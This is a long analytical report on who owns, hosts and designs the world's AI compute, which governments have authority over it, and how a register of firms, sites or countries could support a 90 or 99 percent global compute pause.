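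The buildings have separate owners. Five project companies are constructing data centers with 1,428 MW of IT power. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent these data centers and supply them to Anthropic. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner in New York, Google can take over Fluidstack's lease if Fluidstack stops paying. A register that recorded only legal owners would list AI XPV Platform and the five project companies, and might not mention Anthropic.

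Epoch AI assigns chips to whoever controls them, without strict legal criteria, so the leased TPUs should probably count as Anthropic's. A government could do the same, but it would need to see the leases to know who would control the chips after a default.

### What is changing

Nvidia's sales spread to more customers in late 2025. Its data center revenue grew by 22 percent in the quarter that ended in January 2026. If the hyperscalers' share fell from 60 to 53 percent in that quarter, their purchases grew by about 8 percent and other customers' by about 43 percent. Nvidia did not report the hyperscalers' share for the previous quarter, so part of the shift may have happened earlier.

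In the last quarter of 2025, the hyperscalers received only a little over half of the 2.96 million H100e that Nvidia shipped, but they also received all of the custom chips (TPUs and Trainiums) and most of AMD's chips. This brought their total to about 3 million of the 4.5 million H100e shipped, or 67 percent. Because they already owned 71 percent of the total stock, many quarters like this would slowly lower their share. The doubling of TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 could raise it again.

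Google does not own all of those TPUs. SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that Google would sell TPU systems to several outside customers, and named Anthropic and Meta as large buyers. Epoch AI expects Anthropic to own 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs made in 2026. Epoch AI would overstate Google's share if it kept counting every TPU as Google's.

Anthropic probably still owns a modest amount of compute. The first gigawatt would hold about 1.4 million H100e, but the investors expect to have paid out only $24 billion of their $34.5 billion by the summer of 2027. If chips are delivered in proportion to payments, Anthropic will own about a million H100e by then, and it owned considerably fewer in December 2026.

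Much larger orders are due to follow. Futurum Group's *Broadcom Q3 FY 2026* puts Anthropic's demand for Broadcom's chips at 5 GW next year and another 10 GW the year after. CRN reports that Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone plan to finance more than 20 GW for Anthropic and OpenAI by the end of 2028. At the TPUv7's efficiency, 5 GW is 7 million H100e, more than everything Google owned at the end of 2025. Together with the first gigawatt, that would give Anthropic about 9 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2027, assuming the stock grows 2.5 times from 36 million H100e. It would be one of the largest owners if the chips arrive on time and it leases them the same way rather than renting them from Google's cloud.

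SpaceX's two Colossus sites grew from about 3.4 percent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025 to 4.9 percent in early December 2026. CoreWeave has about 5 percent, so the two companies together now have about a tenth of the total. Their growth may roughly offset any decline in the hyperscalers' share, so the seven largest owners probably still have close to four-fifths of the world's compute.

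Anthropic uses some of the compute that SpaceX has added. Peddie reports in *Anthropic is the supershopper for AI processors* that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX about $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. The deal covers all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, and costs more than twice as much per year as Anthropic's entire 2025 cloud bill.

The leading labs' share of use is probably rising. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, while the world's compute grew about 2.6-fold in the past year. Some forecasters expected each lab to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. At 1,000 H100e per megawatt, the two would have 28 to 33 percent of the operating stock, up from 18 percent a year earlier.

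Anthropic's bills suggest a slower rise. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At $1.50 to $2 per H100e-hour, that would rent 2.3 to 3 million H100e, or 8 to 10 percent of the stock at the time. Anthropic would have to roughly double its fleet to reach 5 GW by the end of the year.

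## Which governments have authority over the compute

The seven largest owners are all American companies, but some of their chips are abroad, where another government controls the police and the power grid. A government can have authority over a data center because the building is on its territory, because one of its companies owns the chips, or because the chips depend on its technology. The United States hosts about 72 percent of the world's AI compute, and American companies own about 82 percent and designed the chips that provide about 96 percent.

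### Where the chips are

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses public data on about 500 AI supercomputers that started running between 2019 and early 2025. A system qualified if it had at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest one at the time. In March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the dataset's total performance and China had 15 percent.

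The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, and the coverage is uneven. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. Pilz and colleagues checked the national shares against other data and think they are broadly right. They are less sure about the trend, since China's share seems to rise from 20 percent in 2019 to 40 percent in early 2022 and then fall.

China's 15 percent share also depends on the unit, because it is based on 16-bit performance. The same dataset has 850,000 H100e in the United States, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. The 16-bit totals suggest that the rest of the world had about another 50,000, which would give the United States about 80 percent, China 10 percent and the EU 5 percent. China's share is lower in H100e, probably because many of its chips lacked a faster 8-bit mode.

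A newer estimate uses customs records, so it doesn't depend on finding individual sites. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so most of them cross a border on the way to their owner. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

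*美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, adds that the United States took 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026. The report wrongly calls Epoch AI part of the University of Washington, but its other main figures match Epoch's. If the United States also took 78 percent in the third quarter, its share of all compute sold since 2022 would rise only to about 73 percent.

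Customs records may not show where a chip goes after its first shipment. A server that arrives in Malaysia is therefore counted as Malaysian unless some record shows that it was shipped on to another country.

### Counts that go wrong

Epoch AI's database of sites is the best source on individual data centers but a poor guide to national shares. Nine of the 69 sites running in September 2026 were outside the United States, and they can't have held much more than 1.2 million of the 13.9 million H100e. Estimating national shares from these sites would therefore put at least 91 percent of the world's compute in the United States. A quoted figure like 93 percent may come from a database of this kind.

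Researchers have found far more of the American compute than of the Chinese. By late 2026, they had measured about 15 million of the roughly 26 million H100e in the United States, or nearly 60 percent. In China they had measured four sites (Horinger, Wuhu, Zhangbei and VNET's) with a total of about 290,000 H100e, or 8 percent of the 3.6 million that China would have with a 10 percent share. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's separate data on GPU clusters, warned readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

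Sites that companies have announced but not built probably distort other rankings. Voronoi ranks the United Arab Emirates second, with more than 23 million H100e, but lists only about 188,000 chips there. Each chip would have to equal 122 H100s, while even Nvidia's B300 equals about 2.5. The ranking gives the United States 39.6 million H100e, more than the estimated operating stock of the whole world, and China only 400,000, less than a tenth of South Korea's total.

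Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* gives the United States 77.6 percent and China 10.8 percent, based on 482 clusters. These figures don't independently confirm the older ones, because the data are a later version of the dataset that Pilz and colleagues used.

### Where the owners are based

Many governments want "compute sovereignty", which usually means having AI computing capacity that other countries can't take away. In *人工智能计算主权*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu break this into three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centers, and which countries' companies supply the chips.

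Nine cloud companies together have about 70 percent of the global market. Three are American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese and three European. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that these companies had AI chips in 132 cloud regions, or clusters of large connected data centers, in 33 countries. The EU had 27 of these regions, the United States 26 and China 22. Brazil was the only South American country with any, and South Africa the only African one.

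According to The Decoder, American companies ran 87 of these regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6. Non-European companies therefore ran at least 21 of the EU's 27 regions, and American companies ran at least 61 regions outside the United States.

The study counts regions, not chips. The United States had only a fifth of the regions but has nearly three-quarters of the compute. The study also leaves out Meta, Oracle, CoreWeave and SpaceX, so it can't be used as a source for world shares. It is more useful for showing how often a country's AI chips belong to somebody else.

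The world shares by owner come from ownership estimates for the end of 2025. The seven largest owners had 78 percent of the 20 million H100e sold by then. Tesla, most of the smaller neoclouds, and American laboratories and businesses probably had another 0.8 million H100e, which brings the American share to about 82 percent. Chinese owners had about 9 percent, including smuggled chips, and owners everywhere else had the remaining 9 percent.

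Some of them are in the five countries with Nvidia's main sovereign AI customers, including Singapore and the UK. If those countries shared the 1.3 million H100e of sovereign AI compute equally, each would have a little over 1 percent of the world's compute. The equal split is arbitrary, so the small percentages in the table below are rough guesses.

The last column lists the compute at sites already named in connection with each of the smaller countries. A dash in the other columns means there is too little evidence here for an estimate.

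| Country or group | Share by location | Share by owner's home | Named sites (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 82% | – |
| China | 10% | 9% | – |
| European Union | 5% | 3% | – |
| United Kingdom | – | about 1% | 5,400 |
| Gulf states | – | – | none |
| Malaysia and Singapore | at least 0.8% | about 1% | 280,000 |
| Japan | – | – | 16,000 |
| South Korea | – | – | 13,000 |
| India | – | – | 2,600 |
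| All countries except the US, China and the EU | 13% | 6% | – |

The EU's share by location comes from Pilz and colleagues' H100e figures. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, also starts from a European share of 5 percent.

The countries in the last row have about 4.7 million H100e on their territory, but the named sites account for only about 320,000, almost all of it in one data center in Malaysia. Most of the rest is probably in the ordinary data centers of American cloud companies and foreign neoclouds, which get less publicity than national projects. Epoch AI's open database of chip imports is the best place to find a fuller breakdown.

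### How far American ownership reaches abroad

American companies own 82 percent of the compute and the United States hosts 72 percent, so American companies must own at least 10 percent in other countries. The share is probably about 11 percent, because foreign companies such as Nebius and G42 own perhaps 1 percent in the United States. That is about 4 million H100e, nearly three times the compute of Colossus 2.

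*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth a total of $360 billion. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, American companies operated 56 percent by value.

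To estimate the total reach of the US government, they added the projects run by American companies abroad to the capacity on American soil. For the domestic part they used a figure of 54 percent from Synergy Research Group:

0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76

Synergy's figure covers hyperscale data centers of every kind, and AI compute is more concentrated in the United States. Using 72 percent instead gives 85 percent. But that calculation assumes that American companies also operate almost half of the compute in China, where Epoch AI knows of no data centers with chips owned by the hyperscalers. Leaving out China's 10 percent gives a better estimate:

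0.72 + 0.18 × 0.48 = 0.81

Using the 56 percent for AI projects gives 82 percent. Both results are close to the 83 percent implied by the table (72 percent in the United States plus 11 percent abroad).

The agreement is encouraging but doesn't prove much. The project data end in the third quarter of 2024 and include plans that may have changed. Richardson and colleagues couldn't identify an operator for 36 percent of the value. Among projects with a known operator, American companies had about 75 percent of the value, and using that share would raise the total to 86 percent.

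### What China has

Before it counts anything bought in 2026, China's compute has two legal sources and one illegal one.

| Source of chips in China | H100e, end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Nvidia chips bought through official channels since 2022 | 0.40 million |
| Huawei chips | 0.70 million |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 0.66 million (0.29–1.6 million) |
| Total | 1.76 million (1.4–2.7 million) |

The total is 9 percent of the world stock at the time, or 7 to 13 percent depending on how much smuggling is assumed. The customs-based estimate of 10 percent is within that range.

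China's official purchases look much larger when measured in chips than in computing power. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million GPUs to China in 2024. Most were weakened H800s or H20s, and a million H20s have about as much computing power as 150,000 H100s. According to 何, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but 10 percent of the compute, so the average chip there has about half the compute of the average chip elsewhere.

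That could change quickly if the United States allowed exports of better chips. It has approved licenses to export the H200, which does as much arithmetic as the H100, but Nvidia hadn't shipped any under them by the end of January 2026, according to Epoch AI. A shipment of 100,000 H200s would add as much compute as about 670,000 H20s.

Huawei is unlikely to make up the difference soon. It reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024 and aimed to make 400,000 Ascend chips in 2025. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

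Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling in two ways. It collected allegations that chips had left legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false reports and undetected cases. It also estimated the number of chips sold on the black market inside China. Every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and their ranges overlap substantially. They aren't fully independent, though, because some sources describe both stages for the same chips.

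Trade records show that Malaysia is one likely route for smuggling chips into China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference was all spent on Blackwell systems at $50,000 per GPU, it would have bought about 64,000 GPUs, or 160,000 H100e, which is a quarter of the median smuggling estimate. The actual number could be lower, because some of the servers may have had no AI chips and smugglers probably charged more than the normal price.

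Chinese companies also use compute that doesn't appear in either of China's shares. As of early 2026, US export controls allowed them to rent advanced American chips in other countries. ByteDance is a customer of Oracle, which reportedly serves its Chinese clients from data centers outside China. Such chips count toward the host country by location and toward the United States by owner. Epoch AI's ownership figures don't measure rentals, so they can't show how much rented compute would add to China's share.

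The Chinese government could order ByteDance to stop using the chips it rents from Oracle, but Oracle could then rent them to someone else. The Chinese government has much more power over the smuggled chips, because their owners are hiding from American investigators and may have no reason to hide from Beijing. Unless China admitted inspectors, a foreign government would have to rely on what China told it about both the smuggled chips and the Huawei chips.

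### The host can cut the power

A government's formal authority can differ a lot from its actual control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) examined where companies in the AI supply chain have their headquarters and where they do their work. Swiss companies held nine positions in the chain, but only one activity took place in Switzerland. Vietnam had one company position and four local activities. The paper concludes that neither a company's headquarters nor its local activity is enough to give a government control.

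The host country has the most direct power over a data center. Under the territorial principle of international law, a state can regulate what happens on its own soil, whoever owns the equipment. It can send inspectors, seize servers or tell the utility to disconnect a building. No other state can send its police there without the host's consent.

The power to shut off a data center's electricity doesn't depend on the chip owner's cooperation. It works equally well on smuggled GPUs, Huawei chips and machines with unidentified owners. A few sites have their own gas turbines, so inspectors might have to shut off the fuel as well as the grid connection.

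The main weakness of relying on host governments is that they may not want to act. Data centers bring investment, and many governments consider local AI chips strategically important. The incentive to hold out also grows as other countries comply. Suppose a country with 1 percent of the world's compute keeps all of it running while every other country cuts its own by 90 percent. The others would have 9.9 percent of the original total, so the holdout's share of the compute still running would rise to about 9 percent. A few countries of that size could use much of the compute that would remain after a 90 percent cut worldwide.

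The rules for hosts are also changing. According to Tech Policy Press, the EU's Cloud and AI Development Act has four sovereignty tiers, with stricter requirements for European ownership and location as the work becomes more sensitive. The act is meant to restrict foreign cloud companies from handling the most sensitive work. If that shifted contracts to European owners, more of the compute in Europe would come under European authority through both ownership and location.

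### The home state can order the company

Under the nationality principle, a state can also regulate its own companies when they act abroad. It can fine a company that disobeys and prosecute its executives at home. This may be the quickest way to make a large cut in operating compute, because a cloud company can shut down servers on several continents remotely.

The United States has used this kind of power over data. In 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused, and the case reached the Supreme Court before Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018. The act requires American providers to hand over data they control even if it is stored abroad. China's laws also require its companies to give the government access to data wherever they keep it, according to Richardson and colleagues.

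The CLOUD Act can require companies to hand over data, but it doesn't authorize the much larger step of switching off a data center. The United States would need another legal basis for a pause, preferably a new law that explicitly grants the power to order one. An order under a general emergency power could be challenged in court, and even a short delay could matter in a crisis.

A company may also receive opposite orders from two governments, because some governments forbid companies to comply with certain foreign laws. The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 forbids European companies, including EU-incorporated subsidiaries of American companies, from complying with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. China's commerce ministry gained a broader power in 2021 to forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustified. To keep its data centers running, a host country could pass a similar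 rule against foreign shutdown orders, and local managers who received such an order would then have to break one country's law.

A dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, shows how quickly such a conflict can escalate. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to gain power over the company's decisions. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in China, which threatened car production in Europe. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Either government could obstruct the company without being able to run the whole business alone.

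Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would usually have to negotiate with host countries before using its power over American operators. They also point out that no government automatically has control when claims overlap. Control then depends on enforcement, whether the company cooperates, and agreements between the governments.

A company can also change its home country. Nebius was the Dutch parent of the Russian internet company Yandex until it sold its Russian business in 2024. If orders from home governments became a serious threat, other owners might move their headquarters or put their chips in a foreign subsidiary. The largest American companies would find this hard, since most of their chips and executives are in the United States.

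### The supplier's state can withhold chips

American companies designed almost all of the world's AI chips. By the end of 2025, Huawei and Cambricon had sold about 0.74 million of the 20 million H100e, or less than 4 percent. If the other Chinese designers had together matched Huawei, the American share would still be about 93 percent. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed GPUs in every foreign AI project for which they had GPU information.

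The United States has unusual power over future compute because its export rules apply to many chips made abroad with American technology, not just to goods shipped from the United States. Since 2022, it has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and several other countries. It could also restrict spare parts, technical support and software updates for chips that customers already own.

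Taiwan and the Netherlands also have leverage, because Taiwan's TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. A supplier agreement would therefore work better if both countries joined, even though they own and host little of the compute.

But existing chips would keep running if new ones were withheld, and most would outlast a pause of one or two years. A lack of parts and updates would cause gradual failures and might leave security holes, but it wouldn't cut compute by 90 percent.

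Smuggling also weakens export controls. An estimated 660,000 H100e reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, or 5 to 6 percent of the roughly 12 million that Nvidia sold in those years. A worldwide control with a similar rate of evasion would use up more than half of the 10 percent allowance. Huawei also got around the controls. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that it used shell companies to obtain more than 2 million pieces of silicon that TSMC made for the Ascend 910B.

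According to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, US policymakers are increasingly interested in chips that can prove where they are. Location checks could expose a server that was supposed to be in Singapore and had moved to China, but they wouldn't turn it off. That would take something like Buterin's proposal, in which chips need a weekly signature to keep running, and it would give much more power to whoever controlled the signing keys.

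Such a lock would spread fairly quickly because the stock is growing so fast. If all new chips had it and the world's compute kept growing 2.5 times a year, the chips with locks would make up:

- 60 percent of the stock after one year
- 84 percent after two years
- 90 percent after about two and a half years

If Chinese designers left it out and kept a 4 percent share, reaching 90 percent would take about three years. Until then, a pause would depend mostly on hosts and owners.

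### Three data centers

The three bases of authority can point to the same government or to several, as these sites show.

| Site | Host | Chip owner's home | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius, Vineland, New Jersey | United States | Netherlands | Microsoft |
| CoreWeave, Norway | Norway | United States | not established |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Johor | Malaysia | not established | not established |

Nebius counts as a Dutch owner, but the US government has nearly all the practical authority over its New Jersey site. US authorities can inspect the building, cut off its electricity and give orders to Microsoft, and they control exports of the Nvidia GPUs that Nebius uses. The Dutch government could order Nebius to shut the servers down, but it couldn't send anyone to check that they were off. In a coordinated pause, Dutch help would be most useful for getting the company's records and reaching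 Nebius sites in other countries.

The positions are reversed at CoreWeave's 42 MW site in Norway. The United States can order CoreWeave to stop the servers, and CoreWeave's American executives would face serious legal risk if they refused. Norway can shut down the site with or without the company's help. If the two governments disagreed, Norway could probably keep the building powered but would struggle to run the cluster for long without CoreWeave's staff and software.

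Malaysia has the only obvious claim to authority over the compute at DayOne Nusajaya, because the data center is there. Singapore may be able to give orders to DayOne, the landlord that runs the building, because the company is based in Singapore. China has a weaker connection, since DayOne began as the international arm of GDS, a Chinese data center company. But Epoch AI's listing did not include the owner or the user of the chips. The United States has a strong claim if the owner is an American cloud company, and China has one if the owner is a Chinese company.

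A pause could start at Nusajaya without anyone knowing who owns the chips, because Malaysia can cut the power. Not knowing the owner matters more afterward, because an inspector would have nobody to ask how many chips there were and couldn't easily tell whether some had left. The gap between Malaysia's and China's trade figures suggests that Malaysian export records wouldn't always show whether chips had left.

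### The smallest sets of countries

The number of governments needed to cover 90 percent of the world's compute ranges from one to about six, depending on the basis.

| Basis of authority | Smallest set | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Location | United States, China, EU and one to three others | 90% or slightly more |
| Owner's home | United States and China | 91% |
| Location or owner's home | United States and China | 93% |
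| Chip designer's home | United States | 96% |

About 87 percent of the world's AI compute is located in the United States, China and the EU. One more country with 3 percent would bring the total to 90 percent. If ten countries shared the remaining 13 percent equally, three of them would have to join. Counting the EU as one government understates the number needed, because each member state controls its own police and would have to enforce the shutdown.

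The Tony Blair Institute writes that the United States and China together control more than 90 percent of the world's AI data center capacity. That agrees with the estimate of 91 percent by owner but not with the 82 percent by location. The estimate by owner is only slightly above 90 percent. If smugglers brought only 0.3 million H100e into China, it falls to about 89 percent. If Epoch AI has misread Nvidia's statements about its largest customers, the American share could be four or five percentage points lower, and the EU would also have to join for the total to reach 90 percent.

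The result for chip designers is the most secure but the least useful for cutting compute quickly, because authority over designers doesn't let the United States turn off chips already running. Combining location and ownership is more practical, since it lets the United States and China act on everything within their borders and on their companies' chips elsewhere. But about 11 of the 93 percentage points come from American-owned chips in other countries. If host countries blocked American orders for a third of those chips, the two governments would fall short of 90 percent.

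## Drawing up the list for a 90 percent cut

Having authority over the world's AI compute doesn't tell a government which chips to switch off. For that it needs a list, and the list has to be nearly complete. The size of a cut is:

Cut = share of world compute under control × fraction of that compute switched off

Compute is "under control" if someone can order the chips to stop and check that they did. A 90 percent cut therefore requires control of at least 90 percent of the world's compute, and if the share is exactly 90 percent, every controlled chip must be shut off. If the governments involved control 90 percent but leave a tenth of that compute running, the cut is 81 percent.

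An 81 percent cut leaves almost twice as much compute running as a 90 percent cut. Of the about 36 million H100e operating in December 2026, 6.8 million would remain after an 81 percent cut and 3.6 million after a 90 percent cut.

Each percentage point of the world's compute that governments exempt adds a point to the share they must control. If they agree to keep 4 percent on for hospitals, search engines and other services, they need control of 94 percent. They can exempt at most 10 percent, which would require control of every AI chip in the world.

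Google and Meta used about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2025 for internal purposes outside their AI labs, such as search features and choosing which ads and posts to show. This was 9 percent of the operating stock, so exempting all of it would use up nearly the whole allowance on two companies. A government would have to decide which parts of those services matter enough to exempt.

### The list by firm

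The table uses ownership shares from the end of 2025, which have probably changed little since. The last column applies them to the stock of December 2026.

| Owners that switch off | Share controlled | Cut if each keeps a tenth running | Left running if all chips go off (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers | 71% | 64% | 10.4 million |
| Plus CoreWeave and SpaceX | 78% | 70% | 7.9 million |
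| Plus all Chinese buyers | 84% | 76% | 5.8 million |
| Plus chips smuggled to China | 87% | 78% | 4.7 million |
| Every owner in the world | 100% | 90% | 0 |

Closing only the five hyperscalers' compute would leave nearly three times as much running as the target allows. Adding the two other large American owners and every official Chinese buyer brings the cut to 84 percent. The last six points have to come from the remaining 16 percent, which belongs to neoclouds, national projects, laboratories and ordinary businesses, so 38 percent of their compute would have to close too.

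China's government could cover about half of those six points by also shutting down the smuggled chips, if Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e is right. Adding Nebius and Tesla would bring the total to almost 89 percent, and about seven neoclouds with 40,000 H100e each would bring it to 90 percent. The list would then have 16 firms outside China, and Beijing would have to handle the shutdowns inside China. With only 290,000 smuggled H100e, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the list would need 25 firms. Both lists are shorter than the central estimate of 45 owners because they assume that Beijing can reach every Chinese buyer and find illegally bought chips.

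Letting each participant keep a tenth of its chips might make an agreement easier to sign, but it would reduce the 84 percent to 76 percent. Even a treaty with every owner in the world would only just reach 90 percent.

### A 99 percent cut

A 99 percent cut, the upper end of Buterin's range, needs the same steps. The seven largest owners and all official Chinese buyers still provide 84 points. The other 15 must come from the remaining 16 percent of compute, so governments would have to close 94 percent of that remainder, compared with 38 percent for a 90 percent cut.

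Server rooms below 1 MW hold an estimated 2.5 percent of the world's AI compute. A 99 percent cut leaves only 1 percent running, so it would require closing at least three-fifths of the compute in these rooms even if every larger site were shut down. Smuggled chips alone amount to about three times that 1 percent.

A 99 percent cut would also involve many more owners. The 45 firms needed for a 90 percent cut leave out 2 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, and a 99 percent cut would have to cover 1.8 million of that remainder. The list would need 180 more names if those owners averaged 10,000 H100e each, or 1,800 more if they averaged 1,000. At that point, a list of owners is probably less practical than a lock built into the chips.

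### The list by site

Closing every site above 100 MW would not be enough, since such sites hold an estimated 54 to 68 percent of the world's compute.

How far the threshold must fall depends on how compute is spread among smaller sites, which nobody has measured well. Suppose 60 percent of compute is in large sites above 100 MW, 37.5 percent is in sites of 1 to 100 MW, and 2.5 percent is in server rooms below 1 MW. A 90 percent cut can leave 10 percent of the total running. If all the server rooms stay on, mid-sized sites with another 7.5 percent of the total can stay on too.

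If half of the middle group's compute is in sites below 10 MW, those sites hold 18.75 percent of the world total. Suppose it is also spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as much compute in sites of 1 to 2 MW as in sites of 2 to 4 MW. The threshold is then:

1 MW × 10^(7.5 ÷ 18.75) = 2.5 MW

The next table repeats the calculation with other assumptions.

| Share in sites above 100 MW | Threshold if half of the middle group is above 10 MW | Threshold if three-quarters is above 10 MW |
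|---|---|---|
| 54% | 2.2 MW | 4.9 MW |
| 60% | 2.5 MW | 6.3 MW |
| 68% | 3.2 MW | 10 MW |

A government planning a cut by site should therefore expect its size cutoff to fall somewhere between 2 and 10 MW. It should also set the cutoff below the calculated value, because estimates of IT power are often wrong by a factor of 1.4. To catch every site above 5 MW, for example, inspectors would need to check all sites with an estimated IT power of 3.6 MW or more.

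The number of sites is uncertain for the same reason. The 46 large sites in the September data and the 28 to 55 that researchers may have missed add up to roughly 90. If these provide 60 of the 90 percentage points, smaller sites have to provide the other 30, or 10.8 million H100e. That would add about 360 sites to the list at 30,000 H100e each, the approximate average for CoreWeave's data centers in mid-2026, or about 1,100 sites at 10,000 H100e each.

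### Sites, firms or countries

| List | Entries for a 90 percent cut | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | About 450 to 1,200 | Small server rooms, AI chips in shared or converted buildings, chips in storage, new sites |
| Firms | About 30 to 100 | Smuggled chips, small buyers, chips held through companies created for one deal |
| Countries | Two to about six | Everything below the national level, and chips in countries that refuse to take part |

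The list of countries is short because it leaves most of the work to each country's government. Even if the United States and China agreed to a pause, each government would still need to know which firms to order to stop and which buildings to inspect.

A list of firms is the best starting point because it is short enough to draw up quickly, and the firms' purchase and deployment records should reveal most of the sites. It is not enough for verification, because inspectors need an address to confirm a firm's report that its chips are off. A list of buildings found independently could also reveal sites that the firm left out.

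A good register would therefore have a separate entry for every site, naming the firm that owns the chips and the governments that can give orders there. The entry for Stargate Abilene would name Oracle as the chip owner and Crusoe as the backup for cutting the power. It would list OpenAI as the user without counting the chips a second time. It would also mark two of the eight buildings as unconfirmed, because their opening date is a projection.

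### How quickly the list goes out of date

The table shows how much of the operating compute an initially complete list would miss if nobody updated it to include new chips, including those installed at sites already listed. It uses both the older estimate of the stock's doubling time, seven months, and the newer one, nine months.

| Age of the list | Omitted if the stock doubles every 7 months | Omitted if it doubles every 9 months |
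|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9% | 7% |
| 3 months | 26% | 21% |
| 6 months | 45% | 37% |
| 12 months | 70% | 60% |

Including expansions at listed sites raises a list's coverage, but the list still misses sites that start running later. The 33 sites in Epoch AI's data that were running in September 2025 had a total of 3.3 million H100e. By September 2026 the same sites had about 6.6 million, and 36 sites that had started running since then added 7.3 million. A list from September 2025 would have covered 23 percent of the measured compute in September 2026 without the expansions and 48 percent with them.

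The share still under control after some time is:

Share controlled = s × (1 − x) + p × x

Here s is the share controlled at the start, x is the fraction of today's stock added since then, and p is the fraction of that added compute that went to listed sites or firms. Suppose s is 95 percent, the list fails when its share drops below 90 percent, and the stock doubles every nine months.

For a list of running sites, the figures above give p = 0.32, and the list fails after about one month. Adding sites under construction would make it last longer, since a large data center is visible long before it opens. If that raised p to 0.8, the list would last a little over five months. A list of firms lasts longer because the same companies keep buying. If listed firms received 85 percent of new compute, the list would last nine months. The hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the stock at the end of 2025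 and received 67 percent of that quarter's shipments, so 85 percent may be too low for a list that starts at 95 percent.

A government could update the chip counts at listed sites every month, search for new sites every quarter and review the list of firms every six months. An annual report like the EU's would be too slow, since a site can double its compute in three months, as Abilene did.

The pause would also have to cover chips that aren't running yet. If sales continued at the pace extrapolated earlier, companies had bought about 50 million H100e by early December 2026, of which 36 million were operating. The other 14 million were in server assembly plants, warehouses or unfinished data centers. Installing a quarter of them would roughly double the compute left running after a 90 percent cut.

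New production would be an even bigger problem. Designers were probably shipping about 11 million H100e a quarter by the end of 2026. If owners kept installing chips at that rate after the cut, world compute would return to its original level in about nine months, well before a one-to-two-year pause ended. Nvidia's unsold stock, which no ownership total includes, would also have to stay where it was. Epoch AI puts that inventory at $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30 percent of Nvidia's recent quarterly sales.

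### How far back a cut takes the world

A 90 percent cut would undo a little more than three doublings of the world's AI compute. That is 23 months of growth if compute doubles every seven months, or 30 months if it doubles every nine. The actual time is between the two. The cut would leave 3.6 million H100e, a level the world probably passed in the summer of 2024, because the stock tripled in 2025 from about 5.3 million at the end of 2024. A 99 percent cut would leave 360,000 H100e and return compute to its level at some point in 2023.

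The cut would remove only hardware. Companies would keep the models they had trained and the more efficient methods they had learned since 2024, so AI capabilities wouldn't return to that year's level. Buterin supports the pause because of what people would do with the time. Windows Central quotes his argument that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of work done without that urgency.

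The effect also depends on which chips stay on. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times. The average H100e could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If the newest chips did twice as much as the average and owners kept only those, a 90 percent cut in H100e would leave 20 percent of the capacity for running agents. A government that wants to limit AI agents should choose which chips may stay on, or measure the cut in both H100e and capacity for running agents.

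### Whether a share of all compute is the right target

A critic could object that cutting 90 percent of all AI compute is the wrong target. The five best-equipped AI developers used about 38 percent of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025, and only part of that went to training. A pause meant to stop dangerous new models could let the computers that choose ads or study proteins keep running. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a narrower "Compute Pause Button" that would restrict access to computing resources so that nobody could train dangerously powerful systems.

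The main problem with targeting only the labs' compute is that other chips can do the same work. Switching off all the compute the five labs used would have left about 10 million H100e running at the end of 2025, more than five times what OpenAI had. A cloud company could rent some of those chips to a lab the next day, so a government would have to monitor how every customer used them. Cutting total compute requires knowing much less about what each chip is doing.

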